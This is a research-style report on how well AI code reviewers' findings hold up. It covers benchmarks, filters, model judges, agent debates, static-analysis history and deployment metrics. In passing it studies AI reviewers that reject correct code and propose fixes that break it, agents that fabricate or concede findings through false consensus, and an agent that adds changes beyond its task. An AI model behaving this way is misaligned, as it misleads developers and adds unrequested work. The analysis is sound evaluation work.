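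Some of the labels on the faulty programs were also doubtful. Of the 528 distinct faulty programs in MBPP, 277 did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told reviewers to ignore. When the indentation was ignored, 28 of these appeared to be correct. A reviewer that followed the instruction and approved one of them would be counted as making a false acceptance.

Farrag first checked the labels against the strongest public tests, then looked for valid inputs on which the remaining "correct" programs failed. Farrag found the 79 defective programs mentioned earlier this way. One was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The example in the requirement was also wrong. It gave 4 for an input of 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

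The reviewers' objections were a good guide to these mistakes. Under the longest prompt, 135 of the supposedly correct programs were rejected by at least one reviewer. Farrag had already found defects in 38 of them and confirmed defects in 39 more. For 29 of those 39, a reviewer who rejected the program had named the defect. The requirement was ambiguous for another 29 programs, and Farrag found no defect in 23.

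Some of these decisions depended on a judgment about whether a short exercise should handle very large numbers. Many of the newly confirmed defects were in Java translations, where a whole number can exceed the largest value its type can hold. Python has no such limit, so the original program may work where its translation fails. If Farrag had still counted programs that fail only at a numeric limit as correct, the false-rejection rate for a bare verdict would have been 5.0% instead of 3.7%.

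### Testing an objection with the reviewer's own fix

Jin and Chen proposed a way to check a rejection automatically. Their fix-guided filter compares the submitted program with the fix that the reviewer suggests:

1. The filter acts only if the reviewer rejects the program and supplies a fix.
2. A model writes extra inputs that the requirement should allow.
3. The filter runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on the extra inputs.
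4. If both pass and always give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the rejection to an approval.
5. If the submitted program passes and the fix fails, the filter also approves, on the grounds that the fix broke working code.
6. If the submitted program fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
7. If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the reviewer to judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

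Suppose the reviewer rejects the faulty shop function and proposes `tmp >= 50`. For baskets of 20 and 80 euros, both versions return the same totals, 25 and 80. For a basket of 50 euros, the submitted function returns 55 and the fix returns 50. The rejection stands only if the tests include a basket of exactly 50 euros, where this difference appears.

In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter lowered the average false-rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. However, the MBPP tests never ran, so no fix could fail them.

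Farrag repeated the experiment with the MBPP tests working. Reviewers had rejected supposedly correct Python programs 195 times, and the filter reversed 62 of these rejections.

| Result of running both programs | Rejections | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on every generated input | 39 | Reversed |
| The fix failed where the submitted program worked | 23 | Reversed |
| Different outputs on some generated input | 82 | Kept |
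| The submitted program crashed or never finished, but the fix ran | 35 | Kept |
| Inconclusive | 16 | Kept |

Many of the rejections the filter kept were justified, although it first appeared to have missed two-thirds of the false rejections. The fix and the program labelled "correct" gave different outputs in 82 cases. In 64 of these, the requirement allowed the input on which they differed. The fix gave the right output in 57 of those 64 cases, and the program labelled "correct" did so in two.

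The reversals look worse after the same correction. Only 58 of the 195 rejections were of programs in which Farrag found no defect, and the filter reversed 30 of those. The other 32 reversals approved defective programs that had been correctly rejected, although some of the rejections may have given the wrong reason.

The filter can wrongly reverse a rejection if the generated inputs miss the defect, as in the shop example, or if the fix contains the same defect as the original. A failed fix is also poor evidence that the original works, since a reviewer can find a real bug and repair it badly. Among the programs with planted bugs, the filter approved 11 that reviewers had correctly rejected. Without running the MBPP assertions, it approved 19.

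Bad inputs caused at least five reversals. Some QuixBugs functions search a graph, a network of connected points, and expect each point in a particular form, but the model that generated the inputs supplied the points in the wrong form. On one shortest-path function, the filter reversed two rejections because both programs gave the same result on meaningless input, and two more because the fix failed on such input. A fifth reversal relied on empty graphs.

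The filter doesn't need a large test suite. When Farrag replaced the benchmark's hidden tests with the examples printed in each requirement, the false-rejection rate after filtering was 8.5%, compared with 8.6% with the hidden tests. However, the filter requires code that can run on its own and a reliable way to generate valid inputs, which may be hard to arrange when a change spans several files.

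### A true statement counted as an invention

Most changes in real projects don't come with a complete set of tests, so researchers often use human comments as the answer key. AACR-Bench showed that these comments miss many real issues.

Human reviewers can also be wrong. In their study of instruction files for coding agents, Yang and colleagues had two people check each reviewer's concern, considering whether the author later changed the passage, how others replied, and whether the claim was true according to the code, the documentation and the web. They discarded 25 of 1,987 comments. The first two kinds of evidence are weaker than the third, because authors sometimes accept a mistaken suggestion to get a change merged.

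One example in the study shows how a comparison with human comments can go wrong. A person had confirmed that an instruction file for Microsoft's Azure software was correct because Java 21 was the current long-term support (LTS) release, which gets years of updates. Codex and Claude Code both objected that "Java 25 is the latest LTS" and told the author to update. Yang and colleagues describe this as two model families inventing the same version.

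But Java 25 was released on 16 September 2025 (Reinhold, 2025, *Java 25 / JDK 25*), and Oracle, the company behind Java, lists it as an LTS release. The two versions released since then, Java 26 and Java 27, are not LTS releases, according to Oracle's *JVP Support Roadmap*. Yang and colleagues collected their pull requests from an April 2026 snapshot of public code, so the models reviewed this one after Java 25 had come out, and the models' statement was true at the time.

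The person was probably also right. Java 21 came out in September 2023 and was the latest LTS release for two years, so the comment, if accurate, dates from before 16 September 2025. The researchers restored the project to its state at the time of the review, but they couldn't restore the models' knowledge to the same date. The two models' agreement is also unsurprising, since both could have learned the same fact.

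A verdict on such a finding should therefore state the date it applies to. The models' objection was wrong for the original pull request but would be factually correct for the same file in 2026. It will go out of date if Oracle releases Java 29, the next planned LTS version, in September 2027. Researchers who test models on old pull requests could avoid some of these disputes by putting the date of the change in the prompt. Whether the Azure project should require Java 25 is a separate question, because a library may have good reasons to support an older version.

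### How far experts and model judges agree

A panel of experts can consider context that tests and old comments leave out, but experts often disagree. Pereira and colleagues asked two software engineers and a technical director to sort 60 comments written by GPT-5.2 into the three groups used in CR-Bench-v2: bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. Depending on the pair, two experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments.

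Reasonable people could disagree about one comment, which warned that a change to Django used syntax that requires Python 2.7 or later and would fail on any older versions the project still supported. The claim about Python is true, but the comment was labelled "noise", a category that includes irrelevant comments as well as false ones. An expert therefore has to know which Python versions the project supports and decide whether the warning is worth making.

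Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the benchmark's model judges, agreed with the majority of the experts on 72% of the comments. In most of its errors, it classified a bug hit as only a valid suggestion. All three experts and the model chose the same group for only 17 of the 60 comments.

Pereira and colleagues also tested whether the model could replace one of the three experts. The test leaves out each expert in turn and compares both that expert and the model with the other two. It gives the model an advantage because experts cost more. The model could replace none of the experts with an advantage of 0.1, two with 0.3, and all three with 0.5. The researchers consider 0.3 reasonable for such slow and difficult work, but the result depends heavily on that choice.

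Different model judges can rate the same comments very differently. When GPT-5-mini revised its own reviews, GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of the resulting comments useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 78.5% useful, and DeepSeek V4 Flash only 41.7%. GPT-5.4 gave the highest ratings to all nine reviewers and DeepSeek the lowest, so a team can compare two reviewers only if the same judge scored both.

### Checking comments against the diff

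Whether a review comment fits the diff is a narrower question, and should be easier for a model to answer. Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on this question in *HalluJudge*, using comments from a code reviewer that the software company Atlassian uses internally. The model receives the diff and a comment, and gives a score from 0, if the diff supports every claim in the comment, to 4, if it supports none. A comment with even one unsupported claim counts as a hallucination.

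In one case, the reviewer suggested calling `isPresent()` on a value, as if it were an Optional, a Java container that may be empty. The judge correctly pointed out that the suggestion would not have worked. The diff called `.length()` on the same value, and an Optional has no such method, so the value had to be ordinary text.

Human annotators labeled 32 of 143 comments as hallucinations, with good agreement (kappa between 0.78 and 0.84). The best judge was Gemini 3 with a prompt that made it argue both for and against the comment before deciding. It had an F1 of 0.85 and cost about 1.4 cents per comment, while a direct question had an F1 of 0.82 and cost 0.9 cents.

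These scores may be less impressive than they look. In one row of the published results, the F1 is 0.67, but the precision (0.75) and recall (0.64) in that row would give 0.69. This suggests that the figures are averages of separate scores for hallucinated and sound comments. If so, a judge that called every comment sound would have an F1 of about 0.68.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also report that the judgments were 67% aligned with developers' preferences on 557 comments that developers had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For the direct question, that figure is the average of the share of passed comments that developers liked (69%) and the share of liked comments that the judge passed (65%). But developers liked 66% of all the comments, so the share was only about three percentage points higher among those that passed. The same figures imply that developers liked about 62% of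 the comments the judge flagged.

A filter based on this judge would therefore have removed about a third of the comments that developers liked. These results show that checking a comment against the diff is a poor way to predict whether developers will want it. The judge may still have been right about hallucinations, because a thumbs-up can express politeness or taste as well as agreement.

The check can also delete correct findings. If a bug depends on another file, the diff doesn't contain the evidence for it, so the judge may call a true report a hallucination. The filter in OpenCodeReview, described earlier, avoids this by deleting only comments that the diff contradicts.

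### Asking a second agent to object

Another approach is to have a second agent challenge each finding. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested this on the 100 pull requests of SWE-PRBench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. A reviewer wrote its findings, a critic responded, and the two continued until they agreed or reached five rounds. A model then compared the final comments with the ones people had left.

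| Arrangement | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| Three reviewers and a coordinator | 0.501 |
| Reviewer and critic | 0.457 |
| Reviewer and critic, with code evidence required | 0.533 |

The plain version of the debate did worst. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug and a few doubtful concerns, and the critic accepted them all and added another. The benchmark's judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another case, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic raised a bug that Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand. The reviewer confidently dismissed the concern without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the review left out the bug.

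Qiu and Gill call it false consensus when agents agree because the procedure pushes them to. The agents that endorsed the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw had the same problem on a larger scale.

They then changed the prompts so that the critic had to agree with a finding, cite code that contradicted it, or raise a concern without such code. If the critic cited code, the reviewer had to revise the finding. If the critic only raised a concern, the reviewer had to find code that settled the point and then keep or drop the finding accordingly. This version had the highest score.

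The improvement is promising but uncertain. Qiu and Gill changed the prompts after studying failures on the same 100 pull requests, so the new version may be partly tailored to those cases. They also scored it against human comments, so a correct finding that no human reviewer had raised would have lowered its score.

Having a critic challenge a finding can also make an invented requirement look more credible. In a separate bug-fixing test, the task was to add one option to a tool that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if someone used a reading function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. The main agent then made extra changes, and its patch failed the hidden tests. An agent working alone had solved the same task with a shorter patch.

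### An order of checks

A team can judge most reported issues without a panel of experts. It can start with the check that takes the least effort and stop as soon as a check shows whether the issue is real.

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Run the review again | Whether the objection appeared by chance | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Compare the finding with the diff | Claims that the changed lines contradict | Claims about other code, and whether the issue matters |
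| Ask for a specific input and the requirement it breaks | Whether the objection is definite enough to test | Whether the program really fails on that input |
| Run the submitted program on that input | What the program does | Whether that behavior is wrong |
| Run the program and the proposed fix on many inputs | Where the two behave differently | Which one is right, and any defect they share |
| Have two people check the requirement as it stood on the date of the change | What the program should have done | Ambiguous requirements, which the project's owner has to decide |

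The first check, repeating the review, catches only some mistakes. When Farrag repeated 167 reviews that had rejected supposedly correct programs, 28 ended in approval. The same reviewer can also miss a real bug the second time, so a changed verdict is a reason to look more closely, not proof that the reported issue was false.

For an old pull request, the team can also look for a human comment about the same issue before running anything. A match makes the finding more believable, but the lack of one is no reason to reject it.

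## Why developers abandoned earlier automated checkers

Checking whether a finding is real takes time, and after enough false alarms authors may stop reading the findings. This happened with static analysis tools, which use fixed rules to search code for possible bugs without running it. One rule might flag every file that a program opens and never closes. Companies have used these tools for more than twenty years, so the tools provide the longest record of how people respond to automated objections.

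### True warnings that count as false

Google's engineers count a finding as an effective false positive if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) explains that a correct warning therefore counts if the developer ignores it because they don't understand it, but an incorrect warning doesn't count if it leads to a useful change.

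A Google book chapter on static analysis describes a warning that can be useful even when it is wrong. In Java, calling `contains` on a hash table searches its values, but programmers often mean to search its keys, so a check at Google flags these calls. Sometimes the developer did mean to search the values. The warning is then wrong, but replacing `contains` with the equivalent `containsValue` still makes the code clearer.

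The opposite happened with a check on a text-formatting function that accepts only `%s` as a placeholder. The check correctly warned developers who used other placeholders that they had passed too many arguments. But the developers counted their placeholders and arguments, found that the numbers matched, and reported the check as broken about once a week. The reports stopped when the team rewrote the message to state that only `%s` works.

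The definition therefore measures whether a finding was useful to the developer, not whether it was true. If a reviewer flagged the shop's `tmp > 50` as a "suspicious comparison" and the author changed nothing, the only real bug in the function would count as an effective false positive.

### Three failed attempts at Google

FindBugs is a static analysis tool that looks for common mistakes in Java programs. Google tried three times to make it part of its engineers' work.

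In 2006, Google ran FindBugs every night on all its Java code and listed the warnings on a dashboard. Few engineers visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual routine and made it hard to tell new warnings from old ones.

A small team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Pugh (2012), who led FindBugs, reported in a talk that the engineers said the problem should or must be fixed in over 81% of their 8,000 reviews. But the mistakes "weren't causing problems in production", so fixing them was rarely urgent. Pugh also said that more than 1,500 issues disappeared within several days, so the engineers may have fixed more than 640.

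In its third attempt, Google posted the warnings as comments during code review. It dropped this system when it replaced its review tool in 2011. Developers had lost confidence in the system because of effective false positives. Each developer could also filter the warnings, so colleagues saw different results for the same code. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that by 2014, only 35 developers ran FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them did so just once.

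### How Tricorder removes bad checks

Tricorder, Google's later platform, also posts findings during code review, so its success must have other causes as well. Most of its checks comment only on changed lines by default, and many offer a fix that the author can apply from the review page. Teams can choose extra checks for a project, but individual developers can't adjust what they see.

Google also removed severity ratings from Tricorder. It tried to show only important findings, so that nobody would need to filter out the rest. Developers who could no longer hide warnings began to complain about them, and the complaints exposed faults in the checks. For example, a C++ style checker had also been running on files in another language, Objective-C, and the developers of those files had simply hidden its results.

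A new check has to produce less than 10% effective false positives. To test this, the team runs it on existing code and examines a sample of the warnings by hand. After launch, developers and reviewers can click "Not useful" on a finding, reviewers can click "Please fix", and authors can click to apply a suggested fix. Sadowski and colleagues use these clicks to calculate

not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

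Google puts a check on probation if its rate is 10% or more, and the check's author then has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may switch the check off immediately, although it usually works with the author first. In 2014, a new bug caused a sharp rise in "Not useful" clicks on a documentation check that had already come off probation. The check's author used the click logs and bug reports to find the cause, and released a fix nine weeks later.

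For Tricorder as a whole, the rate was typically about 5% in late 2014, but this is a share of clicks, and developers clicked on few findings. On an average day, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings, which received 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most of the rest were on unchanged lines and never appeared in the review, and Google couldn't measure how many findings developers saw. The rate leaves out findings that developers read and ignored, which Google counts as effective false positives by definition. It also leaves out findings that developers fixed without clicking anything, so the real rate could be higher or lower than 5%.

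### How many false alarms are too many

Coverity, a company that sells a static analysis tool, found that a false-alarm rate above 30% easily causes problems. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), its engineers describe how users start to ignore the tool and then dismiss complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowers their trust further. One programmer rejected a report of a memory error, wrongly insisting that the language standard allows writing one element past the end of an array. For years, Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which involve parts of a program that run at the same time, because these errors were too hard to explain to many users.

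According to Coverity's engineers, people tend to dismiss the whole tool if about the first three reports are false. If 20% of reports were false, independently of one another, the first three would all be false for 0.8% of new users. If 50% were false, this would happen to 12.5% of them. The real percentages are probably higher because false alarms can come in groups, as when one unusual habit in a company's code triggers the same mistake repeatedly.

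In *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Microsoft researchers Christakis and Bird (2016) surveyed 375 of the company's developers about the highest false-alarm rate they would accept. Their answers appear below beside the limits that Coverity and Google set.

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Coverity: trouble above 30% false alarms | Experience with customers |
| Coverity: below 20% for established checks | Company target |
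| Google: below 10% effective false positives | One engineer's choice, made "somewhat arbitrarily" |
| Microsoft: 90% of developers accept a rate of 5%, 47% accept 15% and 24% accept 20% | Survey answers |

Only the Microsoft figures are measurements, and they come from asking people what they would tolerate. Nobody in these studies varied the false-alarm rate and counted how many developers stopped using the tool. Google's engineers say that 10% has since turned out to suit developers and matches the limit in similar systems elsewhere, but that also comes from experience rather than an experiment. The figures also describe different things, since Google's limit counts true warnings that developers ignore.

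Christakis and Bird advise designers to keep the false-alarm rate below 15–20%, although fewer than half of their respondents would accept 15%. When forced to choose, 49.3% of the developers preferred fewer false alarms and 50.7% preferred finding more real bugs. O'Callahan (2017) suggested in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* that some groups of developers had come to accept high false-alarm rates, at least in some fields. A single limit for every team is therefore hard to defend.

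### Why false alarms pile up

Even a tool with few false alarms can end up with a list full of them, because developers fix the real defects and leave the false alarms in place. Andy Chou, one of Coverity's founders, gave this explanation in a one-page paper from 2005, which Reid summarizes in *False positives over time*.

Suppose a tool raises ten new warnings a month, eight real and two false. Developers fix all the real ones before the next month, but the false ones stay on the list. In the twelfth month, the list has eight real warnings and 24 false ones, so 75% of the warnings on it are false, although only 20% of new warnings are.

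Chou listed several remedies for false alarms, including ranking the warnings, marking the false ones and changing the code so that the tool no longer flags it. A code change made only to silence a warning may stop working when the tool changes. Showing warnings only on changed lines, as Tricorder does by default, also hides most old false alarms.

Long lists of old warnings seem to be common. *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?* (Kim and Ernst, 2007) tracked the warnings from three tools on three programs and found that bug fixes removed only 6% to 9% of them over one to four years. The remaining warnings may still have been correct. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) acknowledges that warnings in its own data may have survived because the developers never ran the tool.

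### The same tool at a better time

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company got much better results from its checker, Infer, by changing only when and where developers saw the warnings. At first, Infer checked the whole Android app every night. The team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

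The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review. The share of reported issues that developers resolved rose to over 70%, although the analysis and its false-alarm rate stayed the same. Developers said that warnings about old code interrupted whatever they were working on, while in code review they were already thinking about the change. They also said that the earlier warnings often went to people who had nothing to do with the code.

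This was a before-and-after comparison with very few issues in the first group, so the exact difference is uncertain. The warnings probably differed in importance too, because the code in the nightly check had already passed review and was in use. In a survey at Google, developers called 74% of the issues that appeared while they were compiling new code real problems, but only 21% of those in code they had already submitted. Testing and review had probably already caught the worst problems in the submitted code.

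### What developers say about the tools

False alarms are only one of developers' complaints about static analysis tools. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 20 developers, 16 of them from one large company. Nineteen had trouble understanding the results, 17 complained about how hard the tools were to customize, and 14 complained about the output, including false alarms and the number of warnings. All the participants had used such tools, so the interviews give little evidence about people who never tried one.

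In the Microsoft survey, false alarms ranked third among the complaints, behind unwanted default checks and badly written messages. Missed bugs ranked near the bottom. Only 9% of the developers had used static analysis and then stopped. Of these, 24% stopped because their team no longer required it and 18% because they had moved to a team or company that didn't use it. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of research, reports that developers paid much more attention to security warnings when their project had people responsible for security.

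Developers' preferences are an unreliable guide to which bugs matter. Christakis and Bird examined 256 serious failures in Microsoft's online services and classified 65% as reliability errors. The developers they surveyed ranked reliability ninth among the 13 kinds of problem they wanted a tool to find. A team that removed every check its developers disliked might lose some that prevent serious failures.

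### What a fix rate leaves out

Fix rate is easy to measure, and vendors of model reviewers now report it too. It can identify a check that nobody finds useful, but it favors checks for problems that are easy to fix. Removing a password from code takes a minute, while replacing a weak encryption method may require changes to other programs that exchange data with the one being fixed, so a developer may reasonably leave it for later.

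Fix rate can also fall when a check is working well. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, followed developers at Amazon for up to a year after each first broke one of five rules. One rule flagged code that opened files without closing them. Of the 246 developers who received this warning, 142 (58%) fixed the problem before merging. Later, 62 of the 246 submitted another change to which the rule applied:

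- 48 wrote correct code and got no warning.
- 4 got a warning and fixed the problem.
- 10 got a warning and left the problem in place.

Only four of the 14 developers who got a second warning fixed the problem, a fix rate of 29%. But 77% of the 62 developers had followed the rule without any warning. Developers who accept a rule stop triggering it, so a growing share of warnings goes to those who disagree with it. The fix rates of all five rules settled at around 20%, which made good and bad rules look alike.

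Luo and colleagues suggest also counting true negatives, which here means relevant code that follows the rule. For three of the rules, about half of the developers wrote such code after their first warning, but only about 10% did for a rule about checking who owns a storage location. This doesn't prove that the warnings taught them anything, because the study started following each developer when they had broken the rule, and their later code would probably have looked better even without the warnings.

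### What changes when the reviewer is a language model

Language models can help with the complaint that warnings are hard to understand. *Enhancing Code Quality with Generative AI* (2025) describes a system in which a model rewrites static-analysis warnings in simpler words, with a reason and a suggested fix.

But a clear explanation can also make a false warning more convincing. Shape of Code's *two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010) observes that a developer who doesn't want to work through a complicated warning may either go along with it or assume it is false. Coverity's customers usually assumed such warnings were false, which could leave a bug in place but didn't damage working code. More developers may go along with a fluent objection that comes with a fix. That can do harm, since many of the fixes Farrag's reviewers proposed for correct programs broke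 those programs.

Fix rate would count these harmful changes as successes. Google's definition requires the developer's action to be positive, but a click on "Please fix" doesn't show whether the action was positive. A team with a model reviewer should therefore check a sample of the findings that authors accepted as well as those they rejected.

Developers in the Microsoft survey also said that if results change every time, it is hard to tell whether a fix worked. Coverity bans randomness in its analysis and tries to keep changes in the reported bugs below 5% from one version of its tool to the next. A model reviewer may approve a program that it rejected on an earlier run, as some of Farrag's did, so if an objection disappears after a change, the author can't be sure that the change was the reason. Asking the reviewer for an input that makes the program fail helps, because the author can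 test the fix on that input without running the reviewer again.

A model may also word the same objection differently each time. Coverity's tool records which warnings users have marked as false and marks them again in later runs. Matching a reworded objection to an earlier one is harder, so false alarms an author has already dismissed may come back.

The source of bad findings is also harder to switch off in a language model than in Tricorder, where each finding comes from a particular check that Google can disable without affecting the others. A team could ask its model to label each finding by type, track how often developers reject each type, and hide the types rejected most often. This might work for complaints about style or unstated requirements. But nearly half of the mistaken objections that Jin and Chen classified were claims of a logic error, and a team that hid all such claims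 would also lose many of the real bugs.

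## Records from deployed model reviewers

Companies that run model reviewers keep records much like Google's for Tricorder, counting clicks, replies and code changes. These records cover far more real work than any experiment. But nobody knows beforehand which of the reviewed changes are defective, so the records can't be used to calculate a false-acceptance or false-rejection rate.

### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

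Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the model reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. Over 80% of the reactions to comments were positive.

The lower figure for Codex's code is hard to interpret. The comments may have been less accurate, but an author also loses little by abandoning a pull request that took no effort to write, and if the author abandons it, even a correct comment leads to no change. The reviewer may also miss more of Codex's bugs because the two share an underlying model. In a test on issues that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's code.

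Authors often made the changes with Codex's help, so the 52.7% is weaker evidence that the comments were right. A coding agent responding to a review may change the code for a false finding as readily as for a true one.

Anthropic's figures date from March 2026. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its reviewer. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. A low error rate is plausible because the tool's agents check each suspected bug before posting it. But Anthropic doesn't report how many findings engineers marked at all, so the low figure could partly reflect engineers ignoring bad findings without marking them.

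The rise to 54% mainly shows that more changes now get a comment, which would happen even if the comments were wrong. The changes themselves may also differ from earlier ones, since code per engineer had tripled within a year.

### Unmarked, acted on and true

"Not marked incorrect", "acted on" and "true" are three different measures. Suppose a reviewer posts three findings on the original, faulty shop function.

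| Finding | Author's response | Marked incorrect | Code changed | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tmp` is an unclear name. | Renames it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customers with an empty basket pay 5 euros for shipping. | Adds a second, needless check | No | Yes | No |
| The function has no description. | Ignores it | No | No | Yes |

The author marked none of the three findings as incorrect and acted on two of them, one true and one false. The finding the author didn't act on is also true. None of the three mentions the comparison with 50, so the shop still overcharges.

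None of the three measures shows missed defects, because each is a share of the findings that the reviewer reported. Missed defects appear in the records later, if at all, when somebody has to repair or undo a merged change. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged pull requests at OpenAI now need bug fixes afterwards, but they give no figures. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, say that the Claude Code team at Anthropic tries to minimise human review time without increasing reverts (changes undone after merging) or incidents. Reverts and incidents reflect missed defects, but they also depend on the team's tests and on how much code it ships, so a steady count doesn't show that the reviewer is catching the bugs.

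### When developers reply

The largest independent record comes from CodeRabbit's reviews of open-source projects. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that the tool posted on code in 239 GitHub projects between September 2023 and September 2025, then analyzed the 31,073 that received a reply.

| Developer's response | Comments | Share of answered comments | Share of all comments |
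|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 11,297 | 36.4% | 3.4% |
| Asked a colleague about it | 2,276 | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| Rejected it | 17,500 | 56.3% | 5.3% |
| Rejected it as a false alarm (included above) | 7,570 | 24.4% | 2.3% |
| Did not reply | 301,620 | – | 90.7% |

Developers said that about a quarter of the CodeRabbit comments they replied to were false alarms, which amounts to only 2.3% of all its comments. A company could publish the second figure and truthfully say that developers had disputed very few findings. Neither figure is CodeRabbit's real false-alarm rate, because nobody checked the comments without replies.

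The 56.3% figure probably makes CodeRabbit look worse than it was. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees has more reason to write back. The labeling also leaned toward rejection. The researchers sorted 297 replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest, telling it to count a reply as a rejection unless the developer agreed or called in another person. A reply that only asked CodeRabbit a question would therefore count as a rejection.

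In 42% of the rejections, Lin and colleagues considered the comment valid, but the developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose or preferred another style. One developer, for example, had left out error handling because the code was a prototype. Another 10% of the rejected comments were outside the purpose of the pull request, and 5% raised something the developers had already dealt with.

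The remaining 43% were false alarms. In one, CodeRabbit reported a critical bug that would make a program load pages forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loading would end. About 43% of the false alarms came from misreading the code under review, about as many from misunderstanding how the whole system worked, and 10% from not seeing code in other files. Giving the reviewer more files would therefore still leave many false alarms.

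The share of accepted comments rose by about half a percentage point a month. The data end in September 2025, so today's reviewers may do much better.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a team could hide them. The best model had an F1 of 76%, which is modest because always predicting rejection gives an F1 of 72% if developers reject 56.3% of comments. Developers had not rejected about a third of the comments that the best model would have hidden.

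### When developers mark a comment as resolved

AI reviewers' comments appear much better received when the measure is how many discussion threads someone has marked as resolved on GitHub. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*.

| Reviewer | Comments | Threads marked resolved |
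|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

GitHub lets people resolve a thread without changing any code, and a project can require them to resolve every thread before merging. So a resolved thread may mean that the author fixed the problem, dismissed it or just wanted to merge. AI agents resolved about 1,600 of the threads. Codex's 54.8% resolution rate is close to OpenAI's 52.7%, but OpenAI counted code changes, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

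An unresolved thread doesn't always mean that the author rejected the comment. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which the pull request's author had replied. In 114 of them, the author had accepted the comment but not marked the thread as resolved. In 112, the author defended the code as a deliberate choice, and in 67 the author said the comment was wrong.

The strongest predictor of whether developers acted on a comment was whether it included a code change they could apply directly. AI reviewers often offer these. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counted 88,011 such changes in 155,397 conversations started by AI agents, while human reviewers made 25,673. A high resolution rate may therefore partly reflect how easy the fixes were to apply, and fix rate has the same weakness.

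### An industrial record at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) examines a reviewer built with GPT-4 and Qodo software at the home-appliance company Beko. The study covered 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after the tool was introduced. Beko required developers to label every comment on their pull requests before merging. Of 1,408 labeled comments, developers marked 73.8% as "Resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% as "Won't fix", meaning the suggestion was faulty or impossible to carry out. They closed the rest for other reasons.

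A required label is easy to choose carelessly, and the researchers acknowledge that some developers may have picked "Resolved" for comments they hadn't acted on. Going by the labels, developers implemented about 1,040 suggestions, but the researchers counted only 88 commits (saved sets of changes) between the tool's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after a human had commented. One commit can address several comments, but the gap is large enough to make the 73.8% doubtful. The share also varied from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

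Pull requests took an average of 8 hours 20 minutes to close after the tool arrived, up from 5 hours 52 minutes before. Closure times rose in two projects and fell in the third. There was no control group, so other changes at the company could explain part of the increase. Developers may also have spent the extra time fixing real problems. Human reviewers wrote 0.31 comments per pull request before the tool arrived and 0.28 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance, so the tool didn't clearly reduce their work.

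In a survey of 22 Beko developers, 14 thought the tool had slightly improved code quality. Several of the researchers, including a manager, worked for Beko, but those from outside the company wrote up the results. One developer worried that human reviewers would stop looking, assuming the tool had already found any problems. Trębacz and colleagues warn of the same risk at OpenAI.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

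The most public argument about a model reviewer has been in the development of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers send their changes, called patches, to mailing lists, where others review them. In March 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced a system that reviews the patches on the main kernel list and several others. Gushchin works for Google, which pays for the computing, and the system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model.

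Gushchin measured detection using the kernel's "Fixes:" tags, which developers can add when they repair a bug to name the earlier change that caused it. Gushchin took 1,000 recent tagged bugs, without filtering out difficult ones, and Sashiko found 53% of them. A few months earlier, it had found just over 30%.

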